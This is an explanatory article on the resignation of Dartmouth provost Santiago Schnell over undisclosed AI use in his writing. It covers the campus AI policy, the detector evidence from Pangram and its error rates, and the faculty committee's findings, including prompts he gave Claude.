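# Santiago Schnell's warnings about AI cheating and the reaction to his resignation as Dartmouth provost

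## What happened at Dartmouth between August and October 2026?

Santiago Schnell is a Venezuelan-born mathematical biologist who was provost of Dartmouth College, an Ivy League university in Hanover, New Hampshire, from July 2025 until 28 October 2026. In August 2026 he published a guest column in *The Washington Post* about universities and AI cheating. An AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, labelled the column as AI-written. The student newspaper ran more of his writing through the same detector, and Dartmouth's president asked a committee to review how he had used AI. The committee concluded that he had used it in his writing without the disclosure his publishers required, and he resigned the next day.

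Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce and edit text on request. Schnell said he had used one of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT, on the column. Dartmouth supplies another, Anthropic's Claude, to its whole campus.

### Schnell and the provost's job

Schnell grew up in Caracas and studied biology at Venezuela's Universidad Simón Bolívar. He earned a doctorate in mathematical biology at Oxford, then stayed on as a research fellow. He moved to the United States in 2004 to teach informatics at Indiana University. Four years later he went to the University of Michigan, where he became a full professor and chaired a physiology department. In 2021 the University of Notre Dame made him dean of its College of Science, where he oversaw more than 550 faculty and staff.

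Most of Schnell's research concerns enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. When Dartmouth announced his appointment, it credited him with the Schnell-Mendoza equation, a tool for measuring how enzymes work, and with a widely used model of the polymerase chain reaction, the laboratory method for copying DNA. He became provost on 1 July 2025, with faculty appointments in mathematics and at the medical school. His predecessor, the computer scientist David Kotz, later chaired the committee that reviewed Schnell.

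A provost is a university's chief academic officer. At Dartmouth the provost also runs the budget, and Schnell oversaw the graduate school and the schools of medicine, engineering and business. Dartmouth's *Office of the Provost* page lists "overall academic excellence and integrity" first among the provost's duties, followed by research strategy, the curriculum, institutional policies and accreditation. Academic honesty was therefore one of his office's responsibilities.

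### AI on campus before the affair

The field of artificial intelligence traces its name to a research project that brought a small group of scientists to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. Heather Hollingsworth of the Associated Press wrote that Dartmouth "touts itself as the birthplace of AI" in *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), which ABC News ran. President Sian Leah Beilock has called for "more AI" at the university, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Beilock wants the college to be a model for other schools and to help technology companies define responsible use of AI in higher education.

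The rules for students were looser than that ambition might suggest. In August 2023 Kotz, then provost, emailed professors to encourage them to write their own AI rules into their syllabi. He told the student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, that the college had decided against "blanket and broad policies" (*College encourages professors to establish GenAI guidelines*, 2023). What counted as cheating could therefore differ from one course to the next. By 2026 the college required students to acknowledge any generative AI they used to complete coursework, according to Palmer, but the boundaries still confused people. Caroline Menna, a student who had published an op-ed calling for clearer guidance, asked in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine whether she would have to report herself for cheating if she found sources for a research paper through Claude and then realised that the course allowed no AI.

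The college's technology office later issued new guidelines for employees on workplace AI, which it called "general best practices". *Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer* (2026) covered them in the student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, in May. In June a faculty group on AI recommended AI literacy programmes for students and faculty, and a clear policy from every instructor, whether it allowed or banned AI.

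The most contentious issue was a commercial deal with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. In June 2025, just before Schnell arrived, the provost's adviser on AI recommended in a report that the college find a corporate partner among the major AI vendors and add an AI literacy component to every degree programme (Dartmouth, 2025). Schnell later said that a partnership began "moving" in earnest in July, the month he took office. He told the general faculty meeting about it on 10 November, and the college announced it publicly on 3 December. Students would get Claude for Education, a version of Anthropic's LLM for universities, and Dartmouth became the first Ivy League university to adopt AI across the institution (*The Dartmouth*, *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic*, 2026). Schnell defended the deal by citing the college's history, calling Dartmouth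 the place where AI was born and where it could be "reborn for the future of education and research".

Many professors had a particular reason to object. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books to train Claude, and in September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or $3,000 a work. The lawsuit covered publications by more than 130 Dartmouth faculty members, including Beilock. Katie Hornstein, an art historian with a claim in the settlement, asked *The Dartmouth* whether Anthropic's conduct did not mirror the dishonesty that the college's honor code forbids. Others complained about the process. Schnell had written to the faculty in November, in *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI* (2025), that it was his job to "make sure all of your perspectives are represented in this work". But Mary Coffey, another art historian, said she understood from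 members of that group that the college had brought the deal to them only after deciding on it. The group's members did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. A college spokeswoman pointed out that Schnell had announced the partnership at the November meeting, where several professors gave their views.

Faculty interrupted Schnell with the same complaints at a 2026 panel on the deal. He told them that nobody had to use AI in the classroom. When asked about the lawsuit, he said that no court had formally found Anthropic guilty because the company had settled.

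The provost's office had already surveyed faculty about AI in May 2025, under Kotz. About 60% of respondents said it was important for students to learn to use generative AI effectively within the next five years, and another 20 to 25% were cautious but open to using it. A majority were "highly concerned" that it might inhibit critical thinking, spread misinformation, replace close reading and undermine academic integrity and writing. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, citing a 2025 report by James Dobson, an English professor who had advised the provost on AI, said 60% of professors were sceptical of the benefits of engaging with it. The two 60% figures are easy to mix up, but they need not conflict, because a professor can think that students need to learn AI and still doubt that it will do them much good.

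### From the column to the resignation

All dates are in 2026.

- 9 August: *The Washington Post* published Schnell's column, "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem". He argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI.

- 26 August: The news outlet Semafor published an analysis of 310 recent guest submissions to three national newspapers, for which it had used the AI detector Pangram. Ten came out as at least 80% AI, Schnell's among them with a score of 100%. He replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, according to the long extract in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026).

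- 21 September: The student newspaper published its own investigation, *The Dartmouth*'s *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026). Its reporters, Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry, put his 2026 articles and opinion pieces through Pangram and got a median score of 96% "AI-written". Schnell told them that AI was no substitute for his own judgment or authorship.

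- 25 September: Beilock convened a five-member advisory committee, with Kotz in the chair. She asked it whether Schnell had met his publishers' rules on AI, how he had used AI, whether he had been honest about it and whether his use would violate Dartmouth policy, and she wanted answers by 21 October.

- 29 September: Inside Higher Ed reported that some students and faculty were calling for Schnell's firing, in Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash* (2026).

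- 6 October: Schnell emailed the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, which had published a paper of his on chemical kinetics on 16 September, to tell it that he had used ChatGPT in preparing the paper.

- October: Nearly 400 people filled the ballroom of the Hanover Inn for a campus discussion of AI in higher education.

- 27 October: The committee sent Beilock its eight-page report, Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). It found that he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully, had failed to disclose this where publishers required it and "was not forthcoming about his AI use".

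- 28 October: Beilock published the report and announced that Schnell had resigned. Faculty leaders had been due to hold a vote of no confidence in him less than two weeks later.

- 29 October: A three-day conference, "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?", opened on campus to mark the anniversary of the 1956 project. On the same day Schnell referred the Associated Press's questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately respond.

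### His departure and the interim provost

In a message to the campus, Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock wrote that Schnell had resigned as provost "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution" and was leaving the university altogether. "This was his decision", she wrote, and she thanked him for his leadership. She did not give a leaving date or mention financial terms. The resignation was not the outcome of a disciplinary case. The committee had assessed Schnell's conduct under several Dartmouth policies, but it stated in its report that it was not following those policies' complaint procedures and was not recommending disciplinary action.

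The same message named Matthew Delmont as interim provost through June 2028. Delmont, who studies African American history and the civil rights movement, came to Dartmouth in 2019 and had been the associate dean for international and interdisciplinary studies. Dartmouth's *Warren Named Interim Associate Dean for Interdisciplinary and International Studies* (2026) announced that Michelle Warren, a professor of comparative literature, would fill that post in the interim. The student newspaper also lists Delmont among the professors whose publications made them eligible for a share of the Anthropic settlement.

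Dartmouth published an interview with Delmont on 6 November, *A Q&A With Interim Provost Matthew Delmont* (2026). He said his first job as an interim was "to provide stability" by keeping the regular work of the provost's office and the deans moving. He also said he was particularly interested in improving internal communication across the campus over the next 20 months.

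## What had Schnell said about AI and cheating?

In his *Washington Post* column, "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem", Schnell wrote that a degree should "distinguish what students can do independently from what they can ...". Both *The Dartmouth* and Palmer quoted that line, and most coverage gave little more of the column than the line and the headline. The column became known as a piece about students who cheat with AI, although the quoted line is about what a degree should mean.

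### The argument of the column

Judging by the headline and the quoted sentence, Schnell argued that universities' fight against AI cheating missed a deeper problem, and that the answer was to change what a degree certifies. The quotations do not include his own statement of that problem, but his remedy suggests it is that a degree no longer shows what its holder can do without help.

Suppose two students earn the same grade in a statistics course that allows AI. One could have done the analysis alone, but the other could not have started it without Claude. An employer cannot see this difference on their transcripts. Neither student cheated, so detectors and stricter enforcement of the honor code would not help, but a degree of the kind Schnell proposed might.

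The column's web address reads "university fight against AI cheating doesn't go far enough", which is probably an earlier headline. Editors usually write headlines, so neither this wording nor the published headline is reliable evidence of Schnell's own phrasing. "Doesn't go far enough" suggests that universities should do more of what they were already doing, while "a deeper problem" suggests that they were working on the wrong thing. The sentence about degrees fits "a deeper problem" better.

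Schnell's plan still depended on catching or preventing cheating, at least for half of what the degree would certify. To certify what a student can do independently, a university has to either watch them do the work or trust them to be honest about it. A student who secretly used AI on the unaided part would be cheating in the ordinary sense and would end up with a false certificate. The quoted passages give no practical details, such as whether he wanted separate exams, two grades for each course or a new kind of transcript.

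### How far was it a warning against cheating?

Judging by the quoted passages, the column mainly criticized how universities were responding to AI cheating. It treated cheating as a real problem, and nothing in them suggests that Schnell wanted universities to take it less seriously, but he addressed his proposal to the institutions that award degrees. He also counted what students "can accomplish with AI" as an ability worth recording, so he was probably not arguing for keeping AI out of coursework.

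His view on this was close to that of Dartmouth's president, Beilock, who wrote in *The Atlantic* the following month that universities should guide students to "understand and use these tools productively". A university could follow her advice on what to teach and also adopt Schnell's proposal, which was about what to certify.

Later coverage often mentioned the cheating but left out the proposal about degrees. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran in October called the piece a guest column "on AI cheating", although it gave the full headline further down. In *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, his Inside Higher Ed column, Warner (2026) described it as an op-ed "about students cheating by using AI" when he summarised a student's case for firing Schnell. Palmer's account was fuller because she began with the proposal.

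The short versions are not false, since cheating is in the headline, but someone who read only those would probably assume that Schnell had told students to avoid AI. The line about degrees suggests the opposite. This affects the charge of hypocrisy that followed when a detector labelled the column itself as AI-written. Using AI would have broken his own rule if he had condemned its use, but if he argued that people should be able to tell unaided work from AI-assisted work, the awkward question is whether his readers could tell how the column was written.

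### His earlier statements on AI

Before the column, Schnell had said a fair amount in public about AI and education but very little about cheating.

*The Dartmouth*'s *Q&A with incoming provost Santiago Schnell*, an interview from before he took office in July 2025, does not mention AI. The student newspaper asked him about his priorities, federal research funding and whether he would keep doing research. He said he would try. He thought a provost should keep at least one part of their scholarly work going as a "role model" for everyone on campus, and that doing research would help him understand what faculty and students were experiencing. He also found research relaxing, but promised to drop it if it got in the way of the job. He was talking about staying active as a scholar rather than about honesty in writing, but he had offered his own scholarship as an example to the campus a year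 before anyone questioned how he wrote it.

Schnell made his first substantial statement on AI as provost in a letter to the faculty in November 2025. He introduced a 16-member Faculty Leadership Group on AI to advise the deans and senior leaders. The group would help work out where AI could "meaningfully accelerate" the college's mission and where "deliberate restraint" was essential to protect its values and teaching. He gave no example of either. Borrowing from Beilock, he wrote that Dartmouth had a history of embracing technology without sacrificing human judgment, critical thinking and ethics. He asked professors to tell him about their projects with AI or in response to it, and he promised winter events that would build on James Dobson's campus-wide review, *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth* (2025).

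The letter mentioned student learning only in these general terms, and it did not mention cheating, disclosure or writing. The closest it came to a warning was the phrase "deliberate restraint". That may have been the college's wording as much as his, since a spokeswoman used almost the same sentence to describe the group to *The Dartmouth* two months later.

Schnell came closer to discussing honesty in that newspaper's January 2026 article on the Anthropic partnership. He was enthusiastic, saying that AI could be "reborn" at Dartmouth. He also said that Amazon Web Services software included in the deal would let the college lead on the "ethical use of AI" through "guidelines" for students and faculty, so he expected professors to have rules too. The article did not report what he thought those rules should require, or whether they would cover telling readers about AI help.

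Such rules would have had many questions to settle, because Dartmouth was about to give every student an AI assistant for the kind of work professors use to assess what students know. According to the same article, Anthropic advertised Claude for Education as a tool to help students "draft" papers and "work through" homework problems. At a panel on the deal that year, Schnell reassured faculty that nobody had to use AI in the classroom, which addressed professors' freedom more than students' honesty.

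On 30 January, Schnell gave an interview to the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, which the provost's office posted as *Santiago Schnell on EWTN News* (2026). *Ivy League Influencer*, a *National Catholic Register* profile that drew on the interview, reported that he saw generative AI as a potential boon for the liberal arts. In the newspaper's paraphrase, he reasoned that AI might require universities to return to more personal ways of teaching and examining, such as oral exams and the tutorial system, in which a teacher discusses a student's work one-on-one or in a very small group.

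AI can produce a passable take-home essay, but a student would find it much harder to bluff through half an hour of questions about one. This was a hopeful view of AI, though it depended on AI making written work less reliable as proof of learning. Schnell also had personal reasons to like teaching through conversation. In the profile, he credited conversations with a philosophy professor in Caracas for both his faith and his belief in university education, and he had studied at Oxford, where tutorials are a tradition.

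He returned to the subject on 26 February with *The Dartmouth Review*, a conservative student paper. In *An Interview with Provost Santiago Schnell*, he drew human knowledge as a circle, with settled facts in the centre and the limits of what is known at the edge. "AI works pretty well right here in the middle", he said, but not at the edge, where he thought universities should be preparing students to work.

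The paper printed two versions of the second half, so it is unclear how strongly he put it. In one, AI is no help at the frontier and can even be detrimental, while in the other it is "not yet effective" there, which leaves room for it to improve. Neither is a direct quotation. Both are about what AI can do, not whether using it is honest.

The interview also contains his clearest earlier remarks on assessment. He called for "personalized education", in which teachers and students would have assignments "interrogated" in small classrooms, so that the college could be sure students had developed judgment. Together with the oral exams and tutorials he had mentioned a month earlier, this looks like a practical counterpart to the column, because questioning students about their essays shows what they can do independently. Schnell seems to have had the method by February and the proposal about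 degrees by August, although no quoted passage of the column connects the two.

### His defence of AI in writing

Schnell spoke most directly in favour of writing with AI after the column, when reporters asked about his own work. In September he told *The Dartmouth* by email that he used AI for copyediting, "improving clarity and organization" and making writing "more efficient". He said he reviewed the final text and took responsibility for its content.

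He described LLMs as "assistive tools" and wrote that they "do not identify the problem, design the research project" or guarantee that the results, citations and conclusions are right. He rejected the label "100% AI-written" for the *Post* column as inaccurate.

The detector had flagged that email too, so the newspaper then asked Schnell about it. In his reply, as quoted by Warner, Schnell said he had "developed the substance and wrote a draft" before asking an AI tool for help with language and clarity. He accepted several of its suggestions, including reworded sentences, then read the result, made minor changes and sent it. He added, "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature".

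In Schnell's view, a text belongs to the person who had the ideas and answers for the result, even if software chose some of the words. Many people have worked this way with human editors and speechwriters, and many provosts now use AI similarly. In Inside Higher Ed's 2026 survey of chief academic officers, which Palmer cited, 65% said they used AI to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. But a campus memo differs from a signed newspaper column or a journal article, and Schnell's defence did not distinguish between them. In the replies that Warner and Palmer quoted, he also did not say whether someone who writes this way should tell the reader.

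## How reliable was the AI-detector evidence against him?

The first public evidence about how Schnell wrote came from Pangram, an AI detector that Semafor and *The Dartmouth* both used. The faculty-led committee later reached its findings without a detector. Pangram's results were good evidence that an LLM had supplied much of the wording in his recent work, but much weaker evidence about who had written the first drafts. Schnell said he had written them.

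### The two press analyses

Semafor drew its 310 guest columns from a month of *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Pangram labels a text "AI" when it classifies more than 80% of it as AI-generated. Ten columns, including Schnell's, received that label. Pangram flagged parts of another 40 as AI-generated and classified the remaining 260 as entirely human. Semafor published its method and code, so others can check the counts. Semafor also wrote that Pangram had been "very accurate" in Semafor's informal testing, but gave no figures.

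The student newspaper tested only Schnell's writing, using pieces published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pangram rated the older pieces as human, as ABC News reported, and gave high AI scores to the recent ones, which were nine professional articles from 2026. According to Palmer, these included the *Post* column and two academic papers about mathematics.

*The Dartmouth* reported a median score of 96% AI-written for nine pieces by Schnell. Palmer wrote that Schnell's work was 96% AI-written "across the nine", which sounds like a figure for all nine combined. The median is the fifth of the nine scores in order, so at least five pieces scored 96% or more, but the other four could have scored anything up to 96%. A median also gives a short opinion piece the same weight as a long research paper.

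The comparison with his older work is the most useful part of the newspaper's analysis. If Pangram were wrongly flagging Schnell's own style as AI-generated, it should also have flagged what he wrote before ChatGPT existed.

### What a score of 100% means

Pangram is a neural network of the kind that LLMs use. The company trains it on two sets of documents, one written by people and one by AI, until it can tell them apart. It classifies new text by which set the text more closely resembles. It has access only to the finished text, not to drafts, keystrokes or chat logs.

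Pangram classifies a long text in pieces. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran it on economics papers and counted those with at least one 300-word window classed as AI. The overall score estimates how much of the text is AI writing, so a score of 100% means that Pangram classed the whole column as AI. It does not mean that the company was 100% certain, or that the ideas came from a machine.

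A 900-word column makes three windows. If a person wrote one of them and ChatGPT wrote the other two, a perfect detector would give a score of about 67%. But if a person wrote a complete draft and then had ChatGPT reword sentences throughout, Pangram might well class every window as AI and give a score of 100%.

The usual worry about AI detectors is false positives, human-written texts labeled as AI. A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor that the company's false positive rate was 0.01%, or one text in 10,000. At that rate, if people had written all 310 columns without AI, the chance of even one false flag would be about 3%. At a rate of 1%, Semafor should have expected about three false flags, a large share of the ten columns it found. The strength of the analysis therefore depends heavily on whether the company's figure is right.

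The false-positive rate soon mattered less for the *Post* column, because Schnell told Semafor that he had used ChatGPT on it. That ruled out a false positive in the strict sense, where the author used no AI at all. The rate still mattered for the other eight pieces.

### How often does Pangram flag human writing?

In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram claimed 99% accuracy and a false positive rate one-third that of GPTZero, its closest rival. A company's tests of its own product are weak evidence on their own, but several outside researchers have since tested Pangram.

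The best-known test, from the University of Chicago, is the source of the phrase "near-zero error" in *The Dartmouth*'s headline. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, an open-source detector. They used 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and the same number of AI-generated ones, in various genres and lengths, according to Pangram's own page on outside evaluations. They measured the false positive rate and the false negative rate, the share of AI texts a detector misses.

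According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, both of Pangram's error rates were almost zero on medium and long passages. On short texts they generally stayed below 1%. Pangram was also the only one of the four detectors that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The open-source detector did far worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human texts, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Some of the disagreement about whether "AI detectors" work probably comes from treating such different tools as one group.

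The Chicago study supports Pangram, but it was too small to confirm the company's 0.01% false positive rate. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, even a detector that made no mistakes on 1,992 human texts could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, fifteen times Pangram's figure. At that rate, the expected number of false flags in Semafor's 310 columns would still be only about 0.5.

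A larger test came in October 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used the newest version, Pangram 4, to check another detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, almost exactly 0.01%, but with only two errors the true rate could easily be a few times higher or lower.

Smaller checks had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives on 200 human texts from a standard benchmark, and no misses on 200 texts from recent LLMs. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher ran Pangram on 278 student reading responses written before ChatGPT came out, and it rated all of them as human.

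The tests on scholarly writing are closer to Schnell's own work. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that Pangram classed almost none of the economics papers from 2022 as AI. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* ran Pangram on full articles from 13 major journals. It flagged almost no text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. If Pangram often mistook human scientific prose for AI writing, it would have flagged many of the older papers too.

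Pangram's "mixed" labels are less reliable than its "AI" labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was very low when only "AI" labels were counted, but much higher when "mixed" labels were included. The 40 columns that Semafor listed as partly AI-generated may therefore include more mistakes than the ten with the full "AI" label, which included Schnell's.

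All these tests used old human texts, because researchers can be sure that no LLM touched them. But people now read a great deal of AI prose, and some may have started to write like it. The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post about the Schnell case, makes this argument and concludes that a Pangram flag is not "definitive proof" of LLM use. If it is right, the false positive rate could be higher for human writing from 2026 than for human writing from 2019. Imitation alone seems unlikely to take an author from human scores to a median of 96%, but tests on old texts can't rule it out.

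### Can it tell an AI draft from an edited human draft?

The more serious doubts concern AI editing. Jabarian and Imas pointed out that an institution may want to encourage some uses of AI, such as grammar correction, and that these may be hard to separate from other uses. Their comparison of human and AI texts did not solve that problem.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at Notre Dame, Schnell's previous university, tested Pangram in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). They took 642 abstracts of academic papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern LLMs, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They then had an LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, produce three new versions of each abstract. It improved the prose once using only the abstract and once with the full article as well, then wrote a new abstract from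 the article. The researchers counted a text as flagged if Pangram gave it a score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What Pangram read | Flagged, 2013–15 papers | Flagged, 2023–25 papers |
|---|---|---|
| The original abstract | 0% | 14.9% |
| The abstract, rewritten by AI | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| The abstract, rewritten by AI with the article at hand | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| A new abstract, written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% |

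The first column shows that Pangram flagged none of the originals that people had certainly written, so it separated untouched human writing from AI wording very well. Its weakness is that it also flagged about two thirds of the human abstracts that an AI had rewritten. The 14.9% for recent originals is harder to interpret, because some of those authors may have used AI themselves.

Suppose you think a text is equally likely to be an AI draft or a human draft that AI rewrote, and then Pangram flags it. Calculating roughly from these rates, the flag is very weak evidence about which of the two it is. It raises the chance of an AI draft from 50% to about 60% on the figures for the older papers (97.4 ÷ (97.4 + 64.4)), and to about 55% on those for the recent papers.

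These numbers are only a rough guide to Schnell's case. Karr and colleagues asked for better and more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and did not test grammar correction alone. They used an earlier version of the detector, Pangram 3.2, and texts of no more than 500 words. They also counted any score above the halfway mark as a flag, whereas Schnell's column scored 100%. A very high score might distinguish AI drafting from AI editing better than a flag alone does.

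Cases in which authors admitted using AI give a little more to go on:

- Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematician at Berkeley, published an op-ed on university admissions in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, reported that she had used AI only to edit it. The score was 33%, according to Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*.

- Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*. Saunders gives its score as above 70%.

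- Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, wrote a *Wall Street Journal* piece that scored 100%. He said, "I write everything using AI now", as Semafor reported.

The scores rise with the amount of AI work each author described. Schnell's description of light refinement and grammar checks sounds closest to Stankova's account, yet his score was the same as Druckenmiller's. This suggests that ChatGPT reworded more of the column than his description implies, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three cases and relies on the authors' own accounts, which use vague words like "edit".

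Schnell also said the column had gone through "multiple rounds of edits" at the *Post*. That does little to explain the score. If human editors had rewritten much of the text, the detector would probably have classified some of it as human-written.

Karr and colleagues concluded that institutions should treat a detector score as weak evidence and never as proof of misconduct by itself. They recommended also looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosures and the author's own explanation. They cited 2025 research by Mingmeng Geng and Thierry Poibeau on cases in which detectors had mistaken polished abstracts for complete rewrites. Their conclusion is compatible with the Chicago results because Pangram can be very good at finding AI wording and still be a poor guide to whether someone cheated, which depends on what the rules allowed and who did the thinking.

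### Writers whose first language is not English

Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela, also told Semafor there was evidence that detectors "are biased against non-native English speakers, such as myself". Semafor noted that research from Stanford had suggested this. That research dates from 2023, before Pangram published its first technical report, and it tested other detectors. Its finding about those tools was real, but it doesn't show that Pangram has the same bias.

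More recent evidence suggests that Pangram's bias, if it has one, is small. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) used Pangram to check the dissertations of nearly all US doctoral graduates in science and engineering from 2019 to 2026. Pangram gave the researchers free credits and a discount. The study found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of the dissertations from 2026. Many of the graduates came from countries where English is not the main language. If Pangram tended to mistake their English for AI writing, it should have flagged some of the earlier dissertations.

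A weaker, second-hand report concerns African writers. Timi Olagunju had argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors are biased against African writers because these writers learned to write careful, grammatically correct English. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026), a partisan blog post, cites a test by another blogger, Cremieux. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Review* had published before 2024, but more and more of the later ones. Whitcomb acknowledged that the test may be flawed, because the company might have used those old articles to train the detector, as examples of human writing.

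The same flaw could affect the newspaper's comparison with Schnell's earlier work, because his older papers are public too. But Pangram is unlikely to have trained on the application essays, which universities do not normally publish, and its false positive rate on them was still very low for the full "AI" label.

Pangram can still disadvantage non-native writers in another way. Gross and colleagues found that AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries. Many non-native writers use an LLM to polish their own drafts, and Karr and colleagues' results suggest that Pangram will often flag the polished text. The flag would correctly indicate that AI had reworded the text, but a reader could wrongly conclude that AI had done the work. Karr and colleagues warned about this risk, although they did not test multilingual writers.

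Direct evidence about Schnell matters more than any average. Pangram rated his writing from before ChatGPT as human, even though he was not a native English speaker then either. He also said that he used AI. The Floating Continent therefore called the question of bias "irrelevant" in his case, and bias probably does not explain the high scores.

### The emailed statement

Outside a laboratory, people who run a text through an AI detector rarely find out whether the result was right. In September *The Dartmouth* found out, at least in part, whether a detector was right about Schnell's defence of his use of AI.

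He emailed the statement on 18 September, three days before the newspaper published its investigation. In the passages that The Floating Continent reproduced, he wrote that he developed the ideas, did the research, determined the structure and prepared the drafts himself. Pangram scored the statement "100% AI-written". Schnell again said that he had drafted it himself and then accepted rewordings from an AI tool.

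The email's length is unlikely to have distorted the result. Commercial detectors are less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to a summary of the Chicago research by the university's business school, Chicago Booth. The newspaper quoted about 50 words of the statement, so the whole email was presumably longer.

Schnell confirmed that Pangram was right on the basic question of whether AI was used on the email. This makes Pangram's other results for his recent writing more believable, since the email came from the same author in the same year, but it is only one text.

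The episode also supports part of his objection to the label "100% AI-written." If his account of the email is accurate, he drafted it himself and then revised it with AI, and it scored 100%, as you would expect from Karr and colleagues' experiment. The label would then misdescribe how the email was written, and it could be equally misleading for the *Post* column. But the score would have been the same if the tool had composed most of the email from a few notes. The reporters would have needed his first draft or the record of his exchange with the AI tool to determine which account was true.

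## What did the faculty-led committee find?

The committee had some records that the student reporters lacked. It read logs of Schnell's exchanges with Claude on his Dartmouth account and emails in which he explained himself, and checked both against the publishers' rules. In its report, which Dartmouth released on 28 October, the committee concluded that he had broken the AI rules of a chemistry journal and *The Washington Post*, "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and had fallen short of three Dartmouth policies. None of the findings in its summary concerns the quality of his research or the origin of his ideas.

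### The members and their questions

President Beilock appointed five people:

- David Kotz, the chair, a computer scientist and Schnell's predecessor as provost
- Hany Farid, also a computer scientist at Dartmouth
- Odette Harris, a Dartmouth trustee and a professor of spinal cord injury medicine at Stanford
- Peter Orner, who directs Dartmouth's creative writing programme
- Lindsay Whaley, who chairs its linguistics department

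Beilock called the committee independent, but it was made up of four Dartmouth professors and a member of Dartmouth's board. Its chair had held Schnell's job until mid-2025. These ties to Dartmouth matter less because much of the report's evidence is Schnell's own words, which readers can judge for themselves.

Beilock's four questions covered only the work Schnell had published since joining Dartmouth in July 2025. They concerned publishers' rules, his use of AI, his honesty and Dartmouth policy. In announcing the review, Beilock had promised to measure his AI use against "the criteria of the publications to which he submitted his work". The main test was therefore whether he had met each publisher's requirements, regardless of Dartmouth's views on writing with AI.

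### Two cases out of at least 30 writings

Schnell had published at least 30 pieces of writing as provost, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming. Beilock had given the committee less than four weeks, and it decided that it could not review them all. It considered only pieces of which he was the sole or lead author, then concentrated on those that met three conditions:

- The publisher banned AI or required authors to disclose it when he submitted the piece.
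- His own messages, or the logs of his Dartmouth Claude account, indicated that he had used AI on it.
- The published version had no AI disclosure, or an incomplete one.

This was a sensible way to find clear violations quickly, but it cannot show how common they were. The committee looked for pieces with missing disclosures, so the two violations it described do not mean that two in 30 pieces broke the rules. The other pieces might include several more violations or none. The search would also have missed anything Schnell wrote with a personal ChatGPT account and never discussed in a message the committee saw.

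The committee said that it did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to judge whether or how much Schnell had used AI, and that it wrote its report without AI. Palmer noted in her account of the review that experts consider detectors unreliable. Because the committee did not use them, the usual objections to detectors, such as false positives and bias against non-native speakers, do not apply to its findings.

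### What Schnell asked Claude to do

The first violation concerned "Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics", a paper Schnell wrote alone, which the journal *ChemSystemsChem* published on 16 September 2026. Chemical kinetics is the study of how fast reactions go. The second derivative measures how quickly a reaction speeds up or slows down, like a car's acceleration.

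The journal's peer reviewers had asked for major revisions. According to the committee, Schnell then used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript, troubleshoot errors in his code and generate figures. The committee quoted five of his prompts as examples.

In one, he said he was about to submit the paper and asked Claude to imagine being a reviewer with expertise in the field and write its referee report. In another, he supplied the paper's source files and told Claude to "make the corrections to the files, and the repo", meaning the code repository. He also asked for any new figures and a description of the changes so that he could look it over.

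A third prompt was about figure 5. He wanted to remove a legend that repeated the caption, and he pointed out that a label overlapped a blue line. He also asked whether Claude could find any "scientific issue", problem or contradiction that should stop him from submitting. In the remaining prompt, he told Claude that he had corrected the introduction himself and had asked ChatGPT to write "a version of the response", presumably his reply to the reviewers. He asked whether Claude would now change anything in its own version.

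Some of this fits what Schnell had said in public. He had told The Dartmouth that he reviewed the final text of his work, and here he asked for a list of changes to review. He had also said that LLMs did not identify the problem or design the research, and none of the five prompts to Claude includes a request for a research question or a theory.

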